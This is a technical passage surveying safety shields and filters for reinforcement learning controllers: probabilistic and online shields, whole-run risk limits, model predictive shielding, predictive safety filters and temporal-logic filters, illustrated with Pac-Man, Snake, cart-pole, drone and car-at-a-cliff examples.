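Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed the scoring method that online shielding uses. They model the other agents as moving at random with known probabilities. In such a model, there may be no policy that is certain to stay safe, so their shield scores each action by its risk of a violation, assuming the safest choices afterwards. TempestPy also computes this risk, but Jansen and colleagues count only violations within the next $k$ steps. If $\textit{risk}_k(s,a)$ is this risk for action $a$ in state $s$, the action's chance of staying safe for $k$ steps is $1 - \textit{risk}_k(s,a)$. They limit the calculation to $k$ steps because the probability of a violation over an endless run is often one whatever the controller does, and the scores would then no longer distinguish between actions.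 Errors in the model's probabilities also accumulate as the horizon grows.

The shield permits an action $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot \textit{risk}_k(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{b}\, \textit{risk}_k(s,b), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1.$$

The shield permits only the safest actions when $\delta = 1$ and every action when $\delta = 0$. Here $\delta$ is a ratio, whereas in TempestPy it is a limit on the risk itself. The table shows three situations in which a robot at a crossing can go left, straight on or right.

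| Situation | Risk left | Risk straight on | Risk right | Highest risk allowed at $\delta = 0.5$ | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0 | left |
| Busy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | left, straight on |
| Cornered | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | left, straight on |

Because $\delta$ is at most 1, the safest action always satisfies the inequality, so the shield permits at least one action in every state. Since the safest action is always permitted, the lowest achievable risk in each state is the same with and without the shield. A program can therefore compute the shield for one state without first working out what it permits in others, and can wait to do so until that state is about to occur.

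### Hours of computation for Pac-Man

Jansen and colleagues still computed their shields in advance. One of their tests was Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. A full model of one maze has about $10^{50}$ states, because it records which dots remain. The dots affect the score but not safety, and leaving them out reduces the model to about $10^{12}$ states. This was still too many for one computation, so they built a separate model for each decision, containing only what could happen within ten steps. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results.

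| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 584 s | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 1,072 s | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 3,681 s | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 19,941 s | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The scores and wins are from 300 training games. In the largest maze, the computation required 269,426 calls to the model checker and took five and a half hours on one processor core. The shield kept the player alive longer there, which raised the score, but the player never won.

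Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the player from being encircled. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately can hide the same danger. Suppose the player is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. The player can escape either ghost by running towards the other, so each calculation may give a risk of zero. The combined risk is then also zero, although the player is trapped, since the two calculations assume escapes in opposite directions.

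Their second test was set in a warehouse where a forklift had to avoid other vehicles. Shielding only the eight crossings closest to the exit raised the forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more made little further difference because a few decisions accounted for most of the danger.

### Working on the next decision during the current move

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield in the time between decisions. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. They call a state in which the robot has to choose a decision state, and the stretch from one decision state to the next a task. In one example, a robot at a junction chooses between a corridor of four steps and two corridors of two steps each. The computation starts as soon as the robot has chosen.

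1. The program builds a small Markov decision process that starts from the present positions of all agents. If the chosen corridor has four steps and the horizon is 15, this model covers 19 steps.
2. During the first four steps, only the other agents make decisions. The model includes every route they might take, with its probability, and therefore every arrangement the robot might encounter at the crossing.
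3. For each exit from the crossing, a model checker computes the lowest probability of a violation over the following 15 steps, assuming that the robot takes this exit and then makes the safest choices.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield applies the threshold to these risks and blocks the exits that fail it.

The method does not need to hold the full model in memory, and it spends no computation on decisions the robot never faces. It also works in environments whose layout becomes known only during operation. The small model is quick to analyse because each state includes the step count, so no state can recur and the model checker has no loops to resolve.

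Each exit has a single risk, averaged over the positions the other agents might occupy when the robot arrives. This average can be badly out of date by then. Suppose another robot will take the left exit with probability 0.1 and the right exit with probability 0.9, and the two robots will collide if they take the same exit. The risks are 0.1 and 0.9, so with $\delta = 0.5$ the shield permits only the left exit. If the other robot turns left, the shield still permits only the left exit, and taking it leads to a collision.

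Könighofer and colleagues therefore recompute the risks whenever another agent makes a decision, if enough time remains. The model checker can reuse most of its earlier computation, since the probabilities stay the same and only the starting state changes. An exit whose risk was zero needs no update, because it was safe for every decision the other agents might have made.

Computation time has no upper limit, so the robot may reach the crossing before the answer is ready and must then be able to wait. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method for systems in which the average time between decisions is longer than the average computation. Waiting must also be safe, but the computed risks do not cover a robot that stands still in a narrow corridor while another vehicle approaches, because every agent in the small model moves at each step.

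### The two-player Snake study

Könighofer and colleagues tested online shielding on a version of the computer game Snake. Two snakes move through a maze of corridors, and each crossing is a decision state. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before the other does, or by cutting off its opponent. The shield has to prevent the snake from colliding with its own body or the other snake.

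They measured 200 shield computations for each horizon from 10 to 29 steps, with snakes of length 10 and 15.

| Horizon | Computation time |
|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | always under 1 s |
| 20 steps | under 1 s on average, about 3 s at worst |
| close to 30 steps | more than 10 s on average, minutes at worst |

Computation time grew exponentially with the horizon but hardly depended on the length of the snakes, even though longer snakes can take up exponentially more positions in the maze. A shield for the whole game with a horizon close to 30 would take days to compute in advance, because the game has thousands of decision states. In a factory, where a single task may take minutes, a robot could compute the shield's answers while it travels.

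In the first learning experiment, the shield had a horizon of 15 and permitted only the safest exits. The shielded snake lost no training games through collisions. In 100 games after training, it won 96 with the shield still in place, whereas a snake trained without a shield won 54. The setup favoured the shield because the learner's only input was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded snake had no information about the opponent it was supposed to avoid.

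### Removing the shield after training

The later experiments used deep Q-networks, which received the positions of both snakes. The shield had a fixed limit on risk instead of a relative one, and permitted the safest exit if every exit exceeded the limit. Some shields were "informed", meaning the learner lost 100 points for every exit the shield blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly penalize unsafe proposals.

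During training, every shielded snake earned more reward than the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues also interrupted training at regular intervals and let the policies play 1,000 games without a shield. But in most of the experiments, the policies trained under a shield collided more often in these games than those trained without one. The next table gives the final results for a snake whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

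| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, risk limit 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

Without penalties, a learner cannot find out that a blocked exit is dangerous. The informed shields' penalties helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a learner learns more from a collision than from a penalty for an exit that might lead to one many steps later. The informed shield with the limit of 0.01 did reduce collisions considerably for a more cautious snake, which received no reward for cutting off its opponent.

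The four policies differ little in the last column of the table. In 1,000 games, chance alone changes the number of wins by about nine in either direction, so the gap between 906 and 925 may be due to chance. A snake trained without a shield did about as well when it was later given one. In this study, the shield prevented accidents during training but did not produce a clearly better policy, and it had to stay in place afterwards.

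### Where the thresholds fail

With a shield threshold of 0.01, the trained snakes never collided in these games, but neither the finite horizon nor the threshold guarantees this.

A short horizon without a terminal set can lead the system into a state where every action is bad, as it did for the braking car. Suppose a corridor of 20 cells ends in a wall, and the snake cannot turn round. With a horizon of 15, the shield calculates zero risk at the entrance, and by the time the wall is within 15 steps, the snake has no choice left. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision states, which would be enough to detect this wall but not a later crossing from which every exit is a dead end. When every action is bad, the shield must still allow at least one, so it permits the least bad.

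A relative threshold can also permit a very high risk. In the cornered situation in the first table, going left has a risk of 0.4, but the shield also permits going straight on, with a risk of 0.7. In the quiet situation, it blocks an action with a risk of only one in a thousand because a safe alternative exists. TEMPEST's relative threshold has almost the reverse effect because it compares the chances of staying safe instead of the risks. If an action must have at least 0.9 times the best available chance of staying safe, the shield permits all three exits in the quiet situation, but only the left one in the cornered situation.

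With a fixed limit on each step, risk still accumulates over the run, as it does with TempestPy's threshold. If every step carries an independent risk of 1 per cent, the chance of completing 500 steps without a violation is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007,$$

or about 0.7 per cent. For the whole run to have a risk of 1 per cent, the risk per step would have to be about 0.002 per cent. Jansen and colleagues point out that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely even though the shield permits each of them, because each score assumes that all later choices are the safest ones. They consider assuming the worst later choices instead, but the shield might then be too restrictive or leave no action at all.

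### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields that keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a limit $\nu$. One of their examples can be pictured as a robot that has to pass three crossings. At each of the first two, it can take a safe detour or a short cut with a 10 per cent risk of an accident. The third crossing carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. The probability of an accident over the whole run is 0.1 with two detours, 0.19 with one short cut, and 0.271 with two.

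If the limit is 0.2, the robot may take one short cut but not both, so whether it may take the second depends on what it did at the first. A relative shield does not take this into account. With $\delta = 0.5$, it compares a risk of 0.19 with a lowest risk of 0.1 at each crossing and permits both short cuts.

Heck and colleagues propose an optimistic shield, which keeps account of the risk already taken. Let $p_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$, let $\textit{risk}(s,a)$ be the same probability after action $a$, and let $\Pr(h_i)$ be the probability of the path that led to $s_i$. For a controller that doesn't choose at random, the shield permits the latest action $a_t$ as long as

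$$\sum_{i=0}^{t} \Pr(h_i)\,\big(\textit{risk}(s_i,a_i) - p_{\min}(s_i)\big) \;\le\; \nu - p_{\min}(s_0).$$

The robot starts with a budget of $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first short cut uses up $0.19 - 0.1 = 0.09$. The robot reaches the second crossing with probability 0.9, so another short cut would use up $0.9 \cdot 0.09 = 0.081$. This exceeds the remaining $0.01$, so the shield blocks the second short cut.

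Their pessimistic shield starts by assuming that the controller will take every risk it can. It permits a risky action only once earlier cautious actions guarantee that the limit will hold. It therefore blocks the first shortcut and permits the second.

| Shield | First short cut | Second short cut | Risk of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, $\delta = 0.5$ | permitted | permitted | 0.271 |
| Optimistic | permitted | blocked | 0.19 |
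| Pessimistic | blocked | permitted | 0.19 |
| Safest actions only | blocked | blocked | 0.1 |

The optimistic shield works here because the robot has only one path on which it survives. The shield can fail when chance sends the robot along different paths. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the first or the second floor with equal probability. On each floor, a short route always destroys the robot and a long route is safe. The limit on the probability of destruction is 0.5. A robot that takes the short route on only one of the floors meets this limit, but a robot that takes it on both is certain to be destroyed.

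A shield that permits both acceptable policies cannot stop the third. It must permit the short route on each floor, because one acceptable policy takes it on the first floor and the other takes it on the second. The shield observes only the floor on which the robot has arrived, so it cannot determine what the robot would have done on the other. It therefore also permits the policy that takes the short route on both. Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both enforce the limit for every policy and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

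With a limit of zero, every possible path has to be safe by itself, so the safety-game shield can be correct and interfere minimally at the same time. With a positive limit, a shield cannot guarantee both. The optimistic shield leaves every acceptable policy unchanged, but in the lift example it permits the short route on both floors. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but it blocks both short routes in this example, and in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that permits only the safest actions.

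### What a guaranteed limit costs

Other shields fall between these two. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it enforces the limit and cannot permit any further policy without breaking it. For the lift, one saturated shield permits the short route only on the first floor, and another permits it only on the second. A third could let the robot take the short route with a probability of up to one half on each floor. Someone has to choose between them, and each excludes acceptable policies that another would permit.

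Heck and colleagues base this choice on the controller's own behaviour. Their program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then considers each action in the recorded runs, together with the path that led to it, and adds the action if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. The order matters because an action added early may use up risk that a more useful one would have needed.

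The program can also build the shield during operation. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the controller proposes it, and decides whether to approve it only after the run has ended. Approving it immediately would break the guarantee. In the lift example, the program would approve the short route on whichever floor the robot had reached, since it would not yet have approved the short route on the other floor.

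The experiments compared these shields on small simulated tasks. Each table entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state and then the share of the controller's choices that the shield permitted. The additive shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk of any available action by more than a fixed amount.

| Task and controller | Limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive | From recorded runs | During operation |
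|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.047; 84% |
| Drone delivery, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.160; 54% |
| Drone delivery, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% | 0; 72% |

For the greedy controllers, which ignored safety and pursued reward, the constructed shields stayed within the limit and permitted more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. The additive shield often blocked either nothing or as much as the strictest shield. The relative shield of Jansen and colleagues brought no benefit in any of these tasks because the lowest possible risk was always zero, so for every positive $\delta$ it permitted only actions without risk.

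For the random drone, the constructed shields were no more permissive than the strictest one. A controller that chooses at random rarely repeats a path, so choices approved for one path seldom apply to the next. Heck and colleagues also built shields that consider only the current state, not the path. Such a shield permitted 81 per cent of choices for the random drone but only 24 per cent for the greedy drone.

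Providing the guarantee also takes time and memory. In the drone task, the shield built during operation answered about 700 queries per second and needed 432 megabytes, compared with 2,700 queries per second and under 2 megabytes for the strictest shield. In most tasks, the shields built from recorded runs came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. All of these shields require a complete model with exact probabilities.

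The method also assumes that some policy can meet the limit. Over an endless run, such a policy exists only if the robot can eventually reach states where the danger stops or keeps shrinking fast enough, such as a parking bay that no other vehicle enters.

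## Filtering actions with a backup plan

An online shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can let a robot enter a state in which every action is dangerous. Requiring a backup plan that ends somewhere permanently safe prevents this, as a terminal set does for a receding-horizon planner. Several designs therefore let a learned controller act only while such a plan exists. They search for one plan instead of examining every possible future, so they can handle continuous states and actions without dividing them into a grid.

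### Simulating the backup controller

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, combines the learned controller with a backup controller and a set $\mathcal X_{\text{inv}}$ of safe states that the backup controller never leaves. For a car, these could be the states in which it is parked. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state $x'$ to which the learned controller's action would lead.
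2. It simulates the backup controller from $x'$ for up to $k$ steps.
3. If the simulated run reaches $\mathcal X_{\text{inv}}$ without violating a constraint, $x'$ is recoverable, and the shield executes the learned controller's action.
4. Otherwise, it executes the backup controller's action for the current state $x$.

The learned controller takes over again as soon as one of its actions passes the test, so a car that has started to brake does not have to stop.

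The safety proof shows by induction that every state the system visits is recoverable. Suppose $x$ is recoverable. If the shield executes the learned controller's action, the next state $x'$ is recoverable because it has just passed the test. If the shield executes the backup controller's action, the system follows the backup run from $x$, which reaches $\mathcal X_{\text{inv}}$ safely within $k$ steps. From the next state, the rest of that run reaches $\mathcal X_{\text{inv}}$ safely within $k-1$ steps, so that state is also recoverable. If $x$ is already in $\mathcal X_{\text{inv}}$, the backup controller keeps the system there. Since recoverable states satisfy the constraints, a run that starts in $\mathcal X_{\text{inv}}$ is safe forever, provided that the model predicts the system's motion exactly.

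The time for each test grows linearly with $k$. If the test takes too long, the shield can treat $x'$ as unrecoverable and use the backup controller, which is safe to use from $x$. The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues has no such default, so its robot must be able to wait for an answer.

### Balancing a pole on a cart

Unlike a parked car, a pole balanced on a cart falls over at the slightest push, so Bastani uses a linear feedback controller to hold the pole upright and computes a set of states in which this works. The controller has a cost function $J(x)$ that measures how far the system is from rest. If every state with $J(x) \le c$ satisfies the constraints, and $J$ never increases from such a state under the controller, the system stays in this set forever. A program searches for the largest such $c$. To make the search tractable, it replaces each condition $p(x) \ge 0$ with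 the stronger condition that $p$ is a sum of squares of polynomials.

Outside this set, the backup controller is a neural network trained to bring the system to rest. The network does not need a separate proof, because the shield simulates every recovery before relying on it. The proof for the inner set requires polynomial dynamics, which the cart-pole does not have, so Bastani used a degree-five polynomial approximation. Strictly speaking, the guarantee covers only that approximation.

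In simulation, the cart had to move right while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The shield simulated up to 100 steps of recovery. The learned controller had trained on runs of 200 steps. At that length, it never violated the limit and travelled further than the shielded controller. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, whereas the shielded controller stayed safe throughout. Bastani measured distance and safety, but not how often the shield intervened.

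A third version had no recovery network, so the shield permitted only actions that kept the system inside the inner set. It was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved.

### What a weak backup controller costs

From any recoverable state, the backup controller can keep the system safe, so all recoverable states belong to the winning region. If the backup controller is weak, the recoverable states may be only a small part of that region, and the shield then blocks some safe actions.

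For example, suppose the precise car at the cliff has a top speed of 10 and can brake by up to 2 units of speed per step, but can still accelerate by only 1. Suppose also that the learned controller always picks the highest speed from which full braking can stop the car in time. This controller never makes a mistake, so it needs no shield. From $(101, 10)$, it keeps its speed for eight steps, brakes from $(21, 10)$, and comes to rest one cell from the edge after 13 steps.

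A shield permits all of this if its backup controller brakes as hard as possible. If the backup controller slows by only 1 unit per step, it needs 45 cells rather than 20 to stop from speed 10, so the shield permits only the first five steps before intervening.

| State $(d, v)$ | Proposed speed | Distance left afterwards | Needed with full braking | Needed with the weak backup | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
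| $(51, 10)$ | 10 | 41 | 21 | 46 | blocks |
| $(42, 9)$ | 10 | 32 | 21 | 46 | blocks |
| $(34, 8)$ | 9 | 25 | 17 | 37 | blocks |
| $(27, 7)$ | 8 | 19 | 13 | 29 | blocks |
| $(21, 6)$ | 7 | 14 | 10 | 22 | blocks |
| $(16, 5)$ | 6 | 10 | 7 | 16 | blocks |
| $(12, 4)$ | 5 | 7 | 5 | 11 | blocks |
| $(9, 3)$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | blocks |
| $(7, 2)$ | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | permits |

The shield blocks eight safe actions in a row, and the car takes 17 steps to stop instead of 13. A short simulation restricts the car further. The weak backup controller needs one step to lose each unit of speed, so a shield that simulates only five steps never permits a speed above 5, however long the road is.

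### Planning a better recovery

A backup controller that only stops the robot can also prevent it from finishing its task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) describe a robot whose learned controller steers towards an obstacle. Bastani's shield stops the robot, although the robot could have driven around the obstacle. They call the resulting loss "recovery regret". In each state where the backup controller takes over, it is the difference between the best achievable return and the return from taking the backup controller's action and then behaving optimally.

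Their method tests the learned controller's action in the same way as Bastani's. If the action fails, a planner looks for the best sequence of $n+1$ actions to replace it:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n} \; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n) \quad \text{with every planned state recoverable.}$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $Q$ is the learned controller's estimate of the return after the planned steps. In one example, the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but a puddle beyond the planning horizon makes the right side worse. The planner chooses the left because $Q$ accounts for the puddle. If the planner finds no plan, the original backup controller takes over.

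Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows. The computation also grows exponentially, but they found that a fairly short horizon was enough in practice. On 13 benchmarks, their shield intervened 76 per cent less often than Bastani's, and the trained controllers received 29 per cent more reward.

In each state, both shields permit the same actions because both test them with the original backup controller. The learned controller must therefore have proposed fewer actions that failed the test. It receives a large penalty for each failed proposal and can learn from the planner's detours. In the car example, the new method would still block all eight safe actions because the weak backup controller could not stop the car after any of them.

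### Letting an optimiser find the plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, do without a fixed backup controller outside the terminal set. Their predictive safety filter receives the learned controller's input $u_L$ and solves the following problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \| u_L - u_0 \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x,\;\; x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathcal X,\;\; u_i \in \mathcal U,\;\; x_N \in \mathcal X_f .$$

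The filter uses the constraints of receding-horizon control, but its objective contains only the first input. The rest of the plan must be valid but need not perform well, since it only has to show that the system can still reach safety. If a valid plan can start with the learned controller's input $u_L$, the filter applies $u_L$ unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the input closest to $u_L$ that can start a valid plan.

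For the car, let the terminal set contain the parked states. With a horizon of six steps, the optimiser can plan any first action followed by five steps of full braking, which is enough to stop from speed 10. The filter therefore permits every safe action without being given a braking rule. With a horizon of five steps, the filter limits the car to speed 8 everywhere on the road.

The usual proof of recursive feasibility requires a terminal controller that keeps the system in the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the terminal controller keep the system within the constraints forever, so the system may leave the set. In their pendulum experiment, the terminal set contains states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, with a speed of at most 30 degrees per second. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards leaves this set at once but violates no constraints.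 The planning problem may therefore be solvable at one step and unsolvable at the next, in which case the filter has to fall back on the last plan it found.

Suppose this plan had $N$ steps and the filter has executed the first. The remaining $N-1$ steps still lead into the terminal set, so the same problem with a horizon of $N-1$ has a solution. If the full problem is now unsolvable, the filter solves this shorter one and applies the valid input closest to $u_L$. If the full problem is still unsolvable at the next step, the filter uses a horizon of $N-2$, and so on. Once no steps remain, the system is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over. The filter tries the full horizon first at every step, so this fallback restricts the learned controller only while the full problem is unsolvable.

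If the model is exact and the solver returns no answer, the filter can apply the next input of the stored plan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists up-to-date state estimates and a fallback for failed optimisation among the things every safety filter needs.

### Switching, correcting or leaving the choice open

The simplex architecture, which is older than these methods, also hands control to a trusted controller. Engineers first determine a region in which a simple controller is certain to keep the system safe. An advanced controller runs the system until its next action would leave this region, and then the simple controller takes over. Könighofer and colleagues regard Bastani's method as the same architecture. The main difference is that Bastani's shield uses simulation to check whether a state is recoverable, so nobody has to compute the whole region in advance. This is useful for a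 robot that encounters a new arrangement of obstacles every day.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most safety filters either replace an unsafe action with a fallback controller's action or project it onto the safe actions. Suppose the car is at $(26, 10)$ and the learned controller chooses to keep its speed. That would leave 16 cells, but full braking needs 21. The table shows how each design responds with the best possible backup.

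| Design | Test for an action | Response at $(26, 10)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | the next state lies in a region computed in advance | brakes by 2 |
| Simulated backup controller | a simulated recovery succeeds | brakes by 2 |
| Predictive safety filter, six steps | the optimiser finds a plan into the terminal set | brakes by 1 |
| Safety-game shield | the next state lies in the winning region | lets the learner choose between 1 and 2 |

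A larger correction is sometimes better than the smallest one. Braking by 1 takes the car to $(17, 9)$, where it has exactly the 17 cells it needs to stop, so it must brake as hard as possible until it does. Braking by 2 takes it to $(18, 8)$, with five cells to spare. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) criticises filters that minimise only the present correction. Its filter learns to estimate the total correction still to come, so it may intervene early, even when the current action is admissible.

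The safety-game shield leaves this decision to the learner, which has more information about the task. As Heck and colleagues point out, such a shield never blocks a policy that is already safe, whereas the shield with the weak backup controller blocked one eight times. Könighofer and colleagues add that safety-game shields can enforce rules that go beyond single states, such as a requirement that something happen within a certain number of steps. A backup controller could also handle such rules if its model included the state of the rule's safety automaton. But the safety-game shield needs the whole winning region, which is infeasible to compute for many systems with continuous states.

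### Adding margins for disturbances

When wind or friction disturbs the system, one simulated recovery is weak evidence that the real system will recover. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, therefore simulate many recoveries with random disturbances. Their backup controller plans a path to a resting point and uses receding-horizon control to follow it. For each step $t$, they fit a box $B(t)$ around the simulated deviations from the path. A state passes the test if the planned path stays inside the constraints after they shrink by the size of the box, and ends inside $\mathcal X_{\text{inv}}$ with the same kind of margin. For example, if the simulated robots stop up to 0.8 metres beyond the planned point, that point must be at least 0.8 metres from the wall.

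Li and Bastani use results from statistical learning theory to choose the number of simulations so that a state that passes is recoverable with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, apart from a small probability $\delta$ that the simulations were misleading. These limits apply to each test, so the risk can accumulate over a long run. The tests also take a lot of computation, because the backup controller solves an optimisation problem at every simulated step. A single test with 100 simulations of 50 steps would involve 5,000 such problems. Li and Bastani use heuristics to make the method practical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also tests whether recovery is likely enough, and reports that shielding at every step takes up most of the training time.

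Wabersich and Zeilinger instead plan with a single predicted path and tighten its constraints. A constraint $a \cdot x \le 1$ becomes $a \cdot x_i \le 1 - \varepsilon_i$ for the $i$-th state of the plan, where

$$\varepsilon_0 = 0, \qquad \varepsilon_{i+1} = \varepsilon_i + \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}\, \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}} .$$

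The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can correct a deviation. Each step of correction shrinks the deviation to $\sqrt\rho$ times its size, so after $j$ steps it is $\sqrt{\rho}^{\,j}$ times its original size.

Under this rule, the old plan can still be followed, with feedback corrections, after a small disturbance. Suppose a disturbance pushes the system off its plan during the first step. State $j+1$ of the old plan becomes state $j$ of the new one, and its limit loosens by $\varepsilon_{j+1} - \varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\rho}^{\,j}\, \varepsilon$. By then, the corrections have shrunk the deviation by the same factor $\sqrt{\rho}^{\,j}$. The corrected plan therefore satisfies the new limits if the original disturbance was small enough compared with $\varepsilon$. The filter never has to compute the corrections, because the proof only requires that they exist.

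The margins can be large. The pendulum experiment used $\rho = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and a horizon of 20 steps, so the last state of each plan had to keep a margin of 38 per cent. This margin shrank the terminal set from 30 degrees on either side to about 18.6. With a horizon of 58 steps, the margin would exceed 100 per cent and no plan would be valid. If feedback could halve every deviation at each step, the margin would never exceed 4 per cent.

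The filter also restricts its plans to states and inputs for which the model's predictions are accurate enough. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that it keeps the system safe indefinitely with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, if the first problem is solvable and, with that same probability, the bound on the model's error holds at every step. Risk therefore does not accumulate from one test to the next, but the error bound must now hold for all time.

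In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to learn to swing from hanging down to standing upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees on one side or 60 on the other. The initial data came only from around the lower position. After eight attempts of 70 steps each, 30 seconds in all, the pendulum stood upright without ever having violated a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe the computation as real-time, which leaves about 54 milliseconds for each of the 560 steps. They chose $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ by testing them in simulations, so the theorem covers this experiment only if those tests missed nothing.

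If a real disturbance exceeds the margins, even the shortened problem may have no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem for this case. It allows violations of the state constraints but penalises them, so it always has a solution. Under their assumptions, its solutions lead the system back towards the states in which the original filter works.

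### Filters for temporal logic

So far, a backup plan only had to keep the system safe. If a robot must also recharge in time, the backup plan has to reach the charger before the deadline. Suppose the charger is 6 steps away and the robot has 10 steps left. The filter can let the learned controller take two steps away from the charger, which leaves the robot 8 steps away with 8 steps left. After that, the filter has to send the robot straight to the charger.

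*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) builds such a filter for a large class of LTL formulas, using the robustness score of signal temporal logic (STL). The filter replaces planning during operation with a precomputed function $Q(h, a)$, the highest score that the whole run can still achieve if the robot takes action $a$ after the history $h$. If this score is at least 0, the robot can still satisfy the formula, and the filter permits $a$. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the highest score.

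Like a shield built from a winning region, this filter can let the robot put off its goal forever. However, So and colleagues prove that the filter guarantees that the robot will satisfy the formula if every "until", including every "eventually", has a deadline.

So and colleagues tested the filter on a small Crazyflie drone, whose task policy only tried to reach a worksite. The specification also required the drone to fetch a key before passing a door, avoid obstacles, and keep visiting a pile of wood and a saw. The drone crashed when it flew without a filter, got stuck when the filter enforced only safety, and met the specification when it used the full filter. They compare the flight paths but give no intervention rates or computation times. Their proof does not cover this specification, because the visits to the wood and the saw have no deadlines.

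Other filters for STL correct the input one step at a time. They use control barrier functions, which must never become negative, like the function $h$ for the heating deadline. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) applies a sequence of such functions during training. In its simulations, the learner has to meet its STL tasks from the start, including visits to moving targets whose paths it does not know in advance.

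*STL-GCS* (2026) combines planning and filtering. A planner turns the STL formula into sets that change over time, and the robot satisfies the formula by staying inside them. A tracking controller proposes an input, and the filter finds the closest one that avoids obstacles and keeps the robot inside the current set. If no input can do both, the filter lets the robot leave the set by as little as possible but does not relax the obstacle constraints.

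A filter can also monitor the formula without the detailed model of the dynamics that planning requires. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a throttle controller for a simulated F-16, which had to be within a given speed range during the last seconds of each manoeuvre. They compared the controller alone, with a rule-based STL shield, and with a shield that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error margins from past prediction errors. The stress test combined an inaccurate aerodynamic model, sensor noise, slow actuators and sudden changes of the target speed. They conclude that monitoring the specification can make learned flight control substantially more reliable. However, error margins derived from past data may not hold in conditions that those data do not represent.

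## When the model of the environment is wrong or missing

The planner's invariant $\Phi$ and the shield's winning region both come from a model, so the proofs about them hold only for behavior the model allows. A controller that keeps a car from going over a cliff in the model can still send the real car over the edge if the road, the cliff or the distance sensor differs from the model.

### Three faults at the cliff

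Suppose the car is at $(4,3)$, where only full braking is safe. In the model, braking takes it to $(2,2)$, then to $(1,1)$, and then to a stop. If a patch of ice disables the brakes for one step, the real car reaches $(1,3)$, an outcome the abstraction left out, and no action can save it.

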